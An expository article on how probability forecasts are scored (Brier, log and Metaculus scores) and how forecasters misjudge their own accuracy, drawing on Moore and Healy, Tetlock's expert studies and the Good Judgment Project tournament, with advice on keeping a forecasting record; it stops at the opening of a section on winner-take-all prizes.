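# How well forecasters judge their own accuracy: confidence, track records and calibration feedback

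## How forecasts are scored and how people misjudge their own skill

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 10% chance that a government falls before June. Weather services publish these forecasts every day, and economists, intelligence analysts and amateurs on public forecasting websites make them too. Most of these people have some opinion of how good their forecasts are. Meteorologists and statisticians have developed ways to score forecasts, and psychologists have studied how people judge their own performance, so researchers can compare forecasters' opinions of their skill with their scores.

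A forecaster who says "I am good at this" may mean that her 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, that she can tell likely events from unlikely ones, or only that she does better than other forecasters. Each claim needs different evidence, and she can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Calibration, resolution and hit rate

A single forecast is little evidence of how accurate a forecaster is. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound, since it also gave a dry day a 30% chance. An assessor needs many forecasts with known outcomes, and starts by grouping them by stated probability. Calibration is the match between those probabilities and how often the events happen. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution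 Principle*, describes calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes.

Good calibration is easy to come by. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give the example of a weather forecaster who says 50% every day in a city where it rains on half of all days. Her calibration is perfect, and her forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. She lacks resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Pohle treats resolution as the information content of a forecast. (Meteorologists often write "reliability" for calibration, and many psychologists write "discrimination" for resolution.)

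The hit rate, a cruder measure, is the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the highest probability to the outcome that occurred. When a forecaster rates two outcomes equally likely and one of them occurs, Moore and colleagues count half a hit. The hit rate doesn't reflect how sure the forecaster was, so a correct call at 51% counts as much as a correct call at 99%.

### The Brier score, and why honesty pays under it

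Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had long complained that scoring schemes tempted them to forecast something other than what they thought would occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would remove the temptation. For a yes/no question, write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and call the reported probability r. The score is

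(r − outcome)²

and a forecaster's Brier score is the average over all her questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer every time earns 1, and a report of 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose now that a forecaster believes the probability is p and wonders what to report. As she sees it, the event happens with probability p, which would cost her (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, which would cost her r². Her expected score, meaning the average she would get over many such cases if her belief were right, is

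p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the term p(1 − p). The term (r − p)² is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 by saying 90%. Exaggerating therefore worsens her expected score to that of someone who knows nothing and says 50%.

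A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting something other than her belief, and strictly proper if she always expects a worse score by doing so. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives these definitions. The Brier score is strictly proper because it squares the gap between forecast and outcome. If a rule used the unsquared gap as the penalty, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do best to report 100%. The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, because she expects the same 70% of hits whether she reports 51% or 100%.

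The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher scores are better. It is also strictly proper, and it falls to minus infinity if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of zero. Public forecasting platforms use variants of both scores.

Published Brier scores use two different scales, so comparing them can mislead readers. Brier added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which gives twice the score of counting only one. On his scale, the worst score is 2 and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, show that a large geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, also summed over all outcomes.

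In Brier's own worked example, which uses the doubled scale, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44, and the extra 0.02 is the penalty (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01, doubled. Brier remarks that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

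### What one number combines

A Brier score mixes skill with the difficulty of the questions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take it apart, and Merkle and Hartman set out the result:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty is the score a person would get by stating the event's overall frequency every time, so it depends only on the questions. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the event's frequency when the forecaster stated that probability. Resolution here is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency. The table applies the formula to three invented forecasters in the city where it rains on half of all days. Two of them can divide the days into two equal groups, one with rain on 80% of days and the other with rain on 20%.

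| What the forecaster says | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% on the wetter days, 20% on the others | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 100% on the wetter days, 0% on the others | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 80% |

The forecaster who says only 100% or 0% knows as much about the weather as the one who says 80% and 20%. She has the same hit rate and resolution, but her score is 0.04 worse because she overstates what she knows. A client who had her past record could read each "100%" as 80% and each "0%" as 20%, and the corrected forecasts would score 0.16. A client could not correct the forecasts of someone who always says 50%, because they do not separate one day from another. Zhu and Ebert, who work on the verification of weather forecasts, make the general point that one can correct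 calibration statistically after the event, but not resolution. One of Brier's own colleagues made forecasts that could be corrected in this way. In a series of 85, rain did tend to follow the higher probabilities, but the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

Because of the uncertainty term, a score alone proves little. In a desert town where it rains one day in twenty, a person who says 5% every day scores 0.0475 without checking the weather, far better than any of the three forecasters in the table. Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A forecaster's Brier score therefore can't prove that she is better than other people unless they answered the same questions.

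### Three ways of being overconfident

Psychologists long used the word "overconfidence" for several different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated them, and its terms are now standard.

Overestimation is believing that you performed better than you did. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated. Overplacement is believing that you rank higher among others than you do. For example, a student might think she got the best score in the class when half the class beat her. The opposite errors are underestimation and underplacement. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are right. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, these ranges contained the true number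 less than half the time.

A forecaster who believes her Brier score is 0.15 when it is 0.22 overestimates her accuracy. If she also believes this score puts her in the top tenth of a tournament when she is in the middle, she overplaces herself. Her 90% ranges may be too narrow whether or not she makes either mistake.

Overestimation and overprecision are harder to tell apart in data than by definition. Many studies ask people how confident they are in one answer at a time, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of her answer both overestimates her performance on that item and is overprecise about it, and no analysis can separate the two. Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of studies of overestimation had this design. Any comparison of a forecaster's average confidence with her hit rate has the same problem.

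Overplacement raises a different measurement problem. If 93% of drivers claim to be above average, many may be right, and the figure doesn't show which ones are wrong. *Overconfidence is universal?* (Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares each person's claimed rank with their actual rank. In experiments in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, overconfidence varied with the task, the population and the incentives, and in some cases people were underconfident.

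### Why a hard task can produce the opposite errors

Moore and Healy noticed that people tend to overplace themselves relative to others less on the tasks where they overestimate their performance more. They overestimate most on difficult tasks, such as obscure trivia, where they rate themselves below others, and overplace most on easy ones, such as driving.

Even people who aren't vain may misjudge test scores, because after a test they have imperfect information about their own score and worse information about everyone else's. They start from a prior, the score they would have guessed before seeing the test, and adjust it only as far as their information justifies. As a result, their estimates of their own scores stay too close to the prior, and their estimates of other people's scores stay even closer.

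Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a test, but the test turns out to be easy and everyone scores 8. One test-taker's gut feeling is that she scored 8, which is 3 points more than she expected. She does not know whether the test was easy for everybody, she did unusually well, or the feeling is wrong. From experience, she attributes 30% of any such surprise to the test, 30% to her own skill or luck, and 40% to error in the feeling. She therefore attributes 0.9 of the 3 points to the test and 0.9 to herself, and discards the other 1.2. Her estimate of her own score is 5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 6.8. Her estimate of other people's scores is 5 + 0.9 = 5.9, because only the easiness of the test applies to them too.

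On a hard test where everyone scores 2, the same reasoning lowers her estimates. She puts her own score at 5 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 3.2 and others' scores at 5 − 0.9 = 4.1. She therefore overestimates her score by 1.2 points but thinks she did worse than others, whereas after the easy test she underestimates her score by 1.2 points and thinks she did better. On both tests, she and the others actually got the same score.

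Moore and Healy tested the idea on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, each of whom took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. Participants earned up to $25 for their rank on a quiz. They were also paid for predicting scores, under a quadratic rule from the same family as Brier's. Before the quizzes, they expected an average score of 5.36, both for themselves and for another participant drawn at random. The table gives averages from this article and from Moore and Healy's shorter account in *Bayesian Overconfidence*. Participants made the guesses shown after each quiz, before they learned their scores.

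| Quiz | Actual score | Guess for self | Guess for other participant | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

The overplacement column adjusts for the actual difference between the two people's scores, so it does not equal the difference between the two guesses. The signs match the model's predictions. However, scores on the hard quizzes averaged 0.71 out of 10, which left little room to guess too low, so almost any theory would predict overestimates there. The link between participants' earlier expectations and their later guesses is better evidence for the mechanism. For each extra point that participants had expected beforehand, their later guess rose by 0.28 points for the other person and by only 0.08 points for themselves.

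Participants showed no steady improvement in estimating their results over 18 rounds, even though they saw their own score, the other person's score and their rank after every quiz. Moore and Healy had expected this, because if the errors come from sensible guesses based on little information, there is little bad reasoning for feedback to correct. In this experiment, though, the difficulty changed unpredictably from quiz to quiz, so participants could learn little about the next quiz from the result of the last one.

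Overprecision fits Moore and Healy's model less well. Participants were 90.5% confident in ranges that contained the actual score 73.1% of the time, and this excess confidence appeared on both easy and hard quizzes. Moore and Healy say their theory does little to explain this. The theory also doesn't cover wishful thinking or lasting differences between people.

Later work also shows that the pattern for placement has exceptions. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) repeated a 2005 experiment in which people voted on whether a test or a lottery should decide who got a bonus. In the original, most people facing a difficult test with real money at stake preferred the lottery, which looked like underplacement. In the repetition, nearly three-quarters chose the test. However, some of them said they wanted control over the result, so their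 votes may not reflect how they thought they ranked.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, asked 973 US adults to identify which of 18 short videos were AI-generated. The participants expected to get 62% right and got 62.5%, but they overestimated their percentile rank by 12.8 points. Since the task was about as hard as they had expected, the model does not predict an error in either direction. Part of the gap may arise because participants compared themselves with American adults in general, while the researchers ranked them within the sample.

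The model gives no reason to presume that forecasters overestimate their rank. Predicting political and economic events is hard, and on hard tasks people often underestimate their rank even as they overestimate their accuracy. Moore and colleagues report that participants in the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the IARPA tournament, on average rated themselves less expert than their fellow forecasters. "Hard" in the model means harder than the person expected, so a forecaster who has just had a run of unexpectedly easy questions may well overestimate her rank. A forecaster whose questions take years to resolve gets almost no feedback, so her opinion of herself will stay close to where it started.

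## What experts and tournament forecasters believed, and what their scores showed

Political experts often predict where a government or an economy is heading, but the outcome may take years to arrive, and hardly anyone goes back to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked such predictions for about two decades, starting in the mid-1980s. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found experts far too sure of themselves. His next project, with volunteers in the IARPA tournament, found people whose confidence nearly matched their accuracy.

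### Two decades of expert forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). He asked them about subjects inside and outside their fields. Questions usually offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed.

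Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, count about 28,000 predictions in the study, while Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts. The larger total probably counts each prediction's three options separately, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

Moore and colleagues report that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was over 20 points for long-range forecasts in the experts' own fields, and only about 3 points for short-range forecasts outside them. These two sets of forecasts differ in both range and field, so the figures do not show which mattered more. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio show, that events the experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

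Tetlock compared the experts' accuracy with that of a "dart-throwing chimp", which gives each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. Like the weather forecaster who says 50% every day, the chimp is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so an expert gets a better Brier score only if her resolution improves it more than her miscalibration worsens it. Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than the chimp and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

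The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately chosen hard questions. The appendix to Tetlock's book says that the questions had to avoid annoying experts too often with "dumb" ones, and Caplan took this to exclude everything on which a field has reached a solid consensus. In his view, experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but this does not cast doubt on their core findings. He added on Econlib (2007) that the answer options were all sensible, so random guessing (the "chimp") could not produce absurd answers that no expert would give. The laypeople in the study, Berkeley psychology undergraduates, did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing.

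Collins accepts much of this but replies that the fair comparison is with the extrapolation rule, which scored better than the experts on the same hard questions with the same three options. Caplan's objection therefore weakens the popular claim that experts know no more than chimps, but it does not explain why they scored worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of politics. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the experts' overconfidence, because it leaves more room for confidence to exceed accuracy.

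Specialist knowledge helped on at least one subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists, meaning people who had worked on the subject, had an average Brier score of 0.034 on which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, against 0.057 for the others. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, and nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from resolution. Specialists scored 0.097 on changes of national borders and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. The samples were small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and only three countries on the list declared themselves nuclear powers, so the specialists' better score depends on very few events.

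### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock found that style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse, while political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. He called the two types of thinker hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs, who know one big thing, apply a favourite theory to many subjects and more often call outcomes "certain" or "impossible". Foxes, who know many things, combine ideas from several sources and use "however" more and "moreover" less in their explanations.

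Foxes had better calibration and resolution than hedgehogs. Gardner and Tetlock write that foxes as a group beat chance and occasionally the extrapolation rule, while hedgehogs did much worse than chance, but Tschoegl and Armstrong say that neither group beat simple rules. Formal statistical models did better than both groups, chance and the extrapolation rule.

Foxes and hedgehogs also responded differently to surprises. Tetlock used the odds experts had given beforehand to calculate how much an unexpected outcome should change their beliefs. Foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%, according to Collins, and in some exercises hedgehogs revised theirs in the wrong direction. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, which left them little reason to lower their opinion of their own judgment.

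The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. Tschoegl, who once prepared economic forecasts for fund managers, and Armstrong suggest that clients consult an optimistic and a pessimistic hedgehog to learn the range of what might happen. This supports listening to several confident people with opposing theories rather than believing any one of them.

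Open-mindedness could also make forecasts less accurate. When Tetlock split the question of whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios, the experts' probabilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. Foxes found too many of the scenarios plausible. Their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level, even after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%.

### What experts said when they were wrong

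In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock described going back to experts who had forecast the futures of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, once the outcomes were known. Collins writes that across Tetlock's whole project, expertise in a subject raised confidence more than accuracy.

Experts whose forecasts had failed had several ways of explaining the failure away:

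- They had been almost right. An expert who expected Canada to break up could point to the referendum of 1995, in which Quebec rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point.
- They were wrong only on timing, and the event was still on its way.
- Conditions had changed. The forecast assumed that some policy or trend would continue, and it did not.
- Forecasting is a game. Politics is too unpredictable for a failed forecast to count against anyone's knowledge.

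Any of these defences may be true in a given case. Quebec did come close to a vote for sovereignty, and a single forecast is weak evidence, as the rain example showed. But experts applied the defences selectively. Collins reports that many excused their own near misses, but almost none excused their rivals in the same way. He also notes that forecasters who thought themselves good at the start sounded sceptical of all forecasting by the end. An expert who was that sceptical from the beginning should have stated much lower confidence.

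Tetlock and colleagues checked the first defence by rescoring their long-range forecasts as if near misses had happened. The nuclear specialists kept their lead when the researchers counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, and specialists on borders still had no significant lead or deficit when they counted Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan as having seceded. A nuclear war, however, would have reversed the result. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of one in the next ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None occurred, so the specialists scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined. Had one broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. "It nearly happened" is a serious objection when a forecaster's good record depends on one rare disaster not happening, though here it counts against the forecasters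 with the better score.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA began its tournament with five competing research teams. After two years Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four. The team recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. The volunteers were well educated (26% had doctorates), but the team didn't choose them for expertise in the subjects of the questions.

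Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 tournament forecasters on 344 questions over three years. They excluded the superforecasters, a small group chosen for top accuracy, from the second and third years. They measured confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely. Average confidence was 65.4%, and those outcomes happened 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 points. (The article's abstract gives the overconfidence as 3%.) The forecasters also showed resolution, in that they used the whole range of probabilities and the outcomes they felt surer of happened more often.

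Forecasts of complete certainty made up 7.8% of the total and came true 84% of the time, less often than forecasts at 95%, which came true 90% of the time. The least accurate forecasts at 100% were made early in a question's life, when events had the most time to change the outcome. The Brier penalty for this overconfidence was small, because a gap of 16 points adds only 0.16², or about 0.026, when the score counts a single outcome. Under the log score, one wrong forecast of complete certainty would have made a forecaster's average infinitely bad, however accurate the others were.

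The average gap was small, but individual gaps varied. The standard deviation of overconfidence, which measures how far individuals typically were from the average, was between 7 and 13 points depending on the group. Luck accounts for part of this variation. The average forecaster answered 65 questions, and with a 63% chance of being right on each, luck alone would typically shift her hit rate by about 6 points up or down.

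Participants also rated their expertise from 1 to 5 on each question they answered, and these ratings did little to predict accuracy, calibration or Brier score. In the second year, participants were asked which fifth they belonged to, in expertise, among the people answering the same question. Accurate answers would average 3. The actual average was 2.44, so forecasters placed themselves too low even though they were slightly too sure of their forecasts. Moore and Healy's model predicts this combination for hard tasks. But the low average is weaker evidence of modesty than it seems, because participants ranked their expertise, and someone may think she knows less than others about Greek politics yet expect to forecast it better. The average is also over 152,660 forecasts rather than over people, so the most active forecasters count most.

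As a question neared its closing date, forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose together, but forecasters could not tell how their expertise compared with other people's. Moore and colleagues suggest this may be because a forecaster can compare what she knows now with what she knew last month, but has to guess what other people know.

### Training, teams and experience

The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The training took an hour and came before the first forecast. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and guard against both overconfidence and excessive caution. In a quiz, they stated their confidence in each answer and then saw how accurate they had been.

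| Group | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence by about half. More of this change came from lower confidence than from better accuracy, and it lasted through the forecasting year, which ran for about nine months. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the training caused the change, but the experiment does not show which part of the training worked. Every participant also received Brier scores throughout the year, so the same hour of training might help less for people who never see their results.

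Working in teams mainly improved accuracy. Moore and colleagues also credit teams with better calibration, but the evidence for that is weaker. Among forecasters without training, the difference between 4.3 points for those working alone and 2.8 for those in teams was not statistically significant. The teams were also unusual because their members never had to meet and shared no task except being accurate. They had little reason to keep quiet for the sake of harmony, whereas a committee of colleagues might behave differently.

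Forecasters with one, two and three years in the tournament had about the same calibration, even though they saw their scores regularly. They were well calibrated from the start, which left little to improve, but these data still don't support citing years of practice as proof of good calibration. The article is inconsistent about whether calibration improved within a single year.

### Why the two groups differed

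Training cannot account for most of the difference between Tetlock's experts and the tournament forecasters, since volunteers who worked alone without training were overconfident by only 4.3 points, compared with the experts' 12. The difficulty of the questions cannot explain it alone either, because IARPA also picked hard ones and tried to avoid events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance. But most of its questions had only two answers, so someone guessing would be right half the time rather than a third, which left less room for overconfidence.

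Incentives also differed. The experts answered anonymously and had nothing at stake in the survey, while their careers outside it could reward bold claims. The volunteers were paid $150 to $250 a year regardless of accuracy, but they knew that their Brier scores would determine their places on a leaderboard. They could also choose their questions. Someone working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in her group, so she had an incentive to answer only when she expected to beat the median. People who volunteer to have their forecasts scored for months, often spending several hours a week on them, may also care more about accuracy than most commentators do.

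The time horizon may matter most. Tournament questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers as news arrived. Tetlock's experts made a single judgment about events that were often years away. Even without a leaderboard, the experts were overconfident by about 3 points when they forecast the near future outside their own fields, no worse than the untrained volunteers.

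The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for probabilities as well as single figures. The economist Marco Del Negro analysed its forecasts from 1982 to 2022, as Axios reported in *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). The analysis, published on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares the uncertainty that forecasters stated with the size of their errors. The two matched on average for horizons of up to a year, but not for longer ones. Both results come from the same survey of the same profession, so a difference in who took part is unlikely to explain why calibration was worse at longer horizons.

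Campbell and Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* reached a harsher conclusion about the same survey. It examined 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 and found average confidence of 53%, with only 23% correct, The Irish Times (2024) reported. Forecasts made with 100% confidence were right about two-thirds of the time. Del Negro compared stated uncertainty with the size of errors, while Campbell and Moore counted how often forecasts were right, which may be why the two analyses disagree about the short range. Campbell and Moore's economists were experienced and regularly learned the outcomes, but a published growth figure shows an economist only how far off she was that time. She would have to keep count to learn how often the forecasts she makes with 80% confidence come true.

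## How to keep a record that tests your opinion of yourself

A forecaster can keep the record in a spreadsheet. Before she starts, she should write down the opinion she wants to test, for example that her Brier score over the coming year will be 0.15 and that this will put her in the top fifth of a named group. Otherwise, she can decide afterwards that her score was about what she expected.

1. She writes each question together with the rule that will settle it. "Will unemployment rise this summer?" lets her choose later among several months and statistics. A usable version names the agency, the figure, the level and the release date, and states whether revisions count. Without a rule, she has to judge unclear cases after she knows the outcome, and Tetlock's experts readily found that they had been almost right.
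2. She records her probability and the date. A 90% forecast made the night before an election shows far less skill than the same forecast made in the spring. When she changes her mind, she adds a new entry and keeps the old one. If she overwrites it, only her latest and easiest forecasts survive.
3. She fixes the whole set of questions before answering any of them. If she picks questions as she goes, she can pass over the ones that puzzle her, and a good score may then show only that she chose easy questions.
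4. She scores every question, and waits for its closing date. Suppose she gives each of ten events a 20% chance of happening by December, and two of them happen in March. If she scores the settled questions in April, her 20% forecasts have come true two times out of two. If nothing else happens by the end of December, the count is two out of ten, exactly as she said.
5. She compares her scores with those of people who answered the same questions at about the same time. If she skips this step she can still test her calibration, but she learns nothing about her rank, because her score also depends on how hard the questions were.

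A forecaster can check her own judgment without data from other forecasters by comparing her Brier score with the score she should expect if her probabilities are right. The expected score is the average of p(1 − p) over all her questions, where p is the probability she reported. If she says 90% twenty times, she should expect 0.09. If four of those forecasts fail, she scores (16 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/20 = 0.17.

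### What people remember of their results

Without a written record, a forecaster has to rely on memory. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Walters and Fernbach (2021) asked 411 American investors to recall their returns on the two investments that had most affected their portfolios in 2019, and then to look them up. The investors remembered an average return of 44.1% on the more important investment, but reported 39.8% after checking their statements. They remembered an average of 40.6% on the other and reported 33.5%.

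In a second study, 144 investors listed up to ten trades each. They overstated the returns on the trades they remembered (30.6% from memory, 27.0% on their statements) and forgot more of their losing trades (39.7%) than their winning ones (29.9%). Investors who made larger errors of either kind expected to beat the market by more.

In an experiment with 366 investors, Walters and Fernbach tested whether memory affects confidence. A randomly chosen half looked up the returns on their two most important stocks of 2018, while the rest looked up only which sectors they had invested in. Those who saw their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year, and the others by 9.2 points, so looking up the returns removed only part of the overconfidence. Walters and Fernbach concede that some investors may have exaggerated both their remembered and expected returns to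 impress the researchers, though this explains the first two studies better than it explains the experiment. Tetlock's experts misremembered their own forecasts in a similar way.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Luck can make a good forecaster look bad over a short record. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time will miss two out of twenty on average, but she has a 13% chance of missing four or more and looking overconfident. Luck can also hide overconfidence. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time has a 41% chance of missing three or fewer out of twenty, and so looking about right.

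The standard error measures how far luck typically moves an average. For the share of forecasts that come true, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability that each comes true and n is the number of forecasts. At 90%, that is 6.7 percentage points after 20 forecasts and 3 points after 100. Only forecasts at or near 90% count towards those totals, so a forecaster who uses the whole probability scale needs several hundred forecasts to check all of it.

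Comparing two people can take even more questions. Suppose they answer the same ones, and one has an average Brier score 0.02 lower. If the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.20/√n. After 100 questions that is 0.02, as large as the gap itself. Researchers commonly look for a gap of at least two standard errors, because luck alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty. Here that takes 400 questions. A gap of 0.05 would take 64, about as many as the average Good Judgment Project forecaster answered.

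In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers, if they have the resources, to start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions and keep the top 2%. The calculation above suggests that 100 questions are enough to identify a group well above average, but not to rank its members reliably.

All of these calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who forecast a batch of similar events without learning any outcomes along the way should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Someone who forecasts interest-rate cuts in twenty countries, for example, may be wrong about most of them because of one oil shock. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical,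 twenty forecasts give about as much information as four unrelated ones, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4.2.

### What past scores predict

IARPA ran a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in 2018 and 2019. One of its research teams, SAGE, used it to test how well early scores predict later ones. Before the 2018 season, volunteers spent about 50 minutes on tests of reasoning, numeracy, thinking style and political knowledge. The team studied the 326 volunteers who then made at least five forecasts, on a total of 188 questions.

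Test results, together with age, gender and education, accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Adding forecasters' accuracy and activity on the first 80 questions to close raised that share to between 34% and 57% on the remaining questions. The 34% came from average scores adjusted only for the difficulty of each question, and the 57% came from a model that also adjusted for how early each forecast was made and gave more weight to questions that separated good forecasters from poor ones.

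After only 20 questions had closed, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. At that stage, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made was a better predictor than her scores, perhaps because people who update often are more careful. Scores became the best predictor after about 40 questions. In 2019 the team repeated the study with 547 paid online workers, who all had to make at least five forecasts a session, and scores were the best predictor from the start. Skill therefore lasts from one part of a season to the next, but even a model based on 80 or more questions left more than 40% of the differences in accuracy unexplained.

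SAGE also measured overconfidence before any forecast closed, by asking forecasters how confident they were in their answers to a true/false quiz on politics. The volunteers were overconfident by 2 points on average and the paid workers by 15, but overconfidence on the quiz did not consistently predict who would forecast well.

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the evidence about a forecaster's skill into five kinds, roughly from most to least closely related to accuracy: scores on past questions, closeness to the consensus of other forecasters, behaviour such as frequent updating, results on psychological tests, and expertise. They class forecasters' own ratings of their knowledge or predictive skill as evidence of expertise.

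### Public scores and trading profits

Forecasting websites make some of these comparisons for their users. Metaculus, one of the largest, gives two scores based on the log score. For a yes/no question, if p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, they are

baseline score = 100 × log₂(p / 0.5)

peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters)

The baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who always says 50%, and the peer score compares her with the other people who answered. The site averages both over the time the question was open. Suppose she gives an event 80% while everyone else gives it 90%. If it happens, her baseline score is +68 and her peer score is −12. If it does not, her baseline score is −132 and her peer score is +69, because the others were even more wrong. A high baseline total may therefore come from answering many easy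 questions. Peer scores are a better test of rank, but they also depend on who else answered, and an average forecaster in a strong group scores about zero.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance should be willing to buy at 60 cents, and expects to make 10 cents on each contract. With the same judgment, she expects to make $1 if she buys ten contracts and $100 if she buys a thousand. Her profit therefore depends on the size of her stakes as well as her skill, and a fortune made on one large bet reflects only one forecast. A trader who agrees with an accurate market price has no reason to trade, so she earns nothing however good her probabilities are.

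Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, measured how closely profit and accuracy are related. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market in which they had to state their probability before each order. Among those who traded on at least 25 events, the correlation between total earnings and the accuracy of their stated probabilities was 0.55. Profit is therefore some evidence of skill, but not strong evidence. Traders also didn't always act on their stated beliefs. In 16% of orders, they traded at a price that would lose them money on average if the probability they had just stated was right. This was more common when they were closing out an earlier position (28%) than when they were opening a new one (13%).

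### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but if only first place wins a prize, a forecaster's aim changes from scoring well to finishing first.

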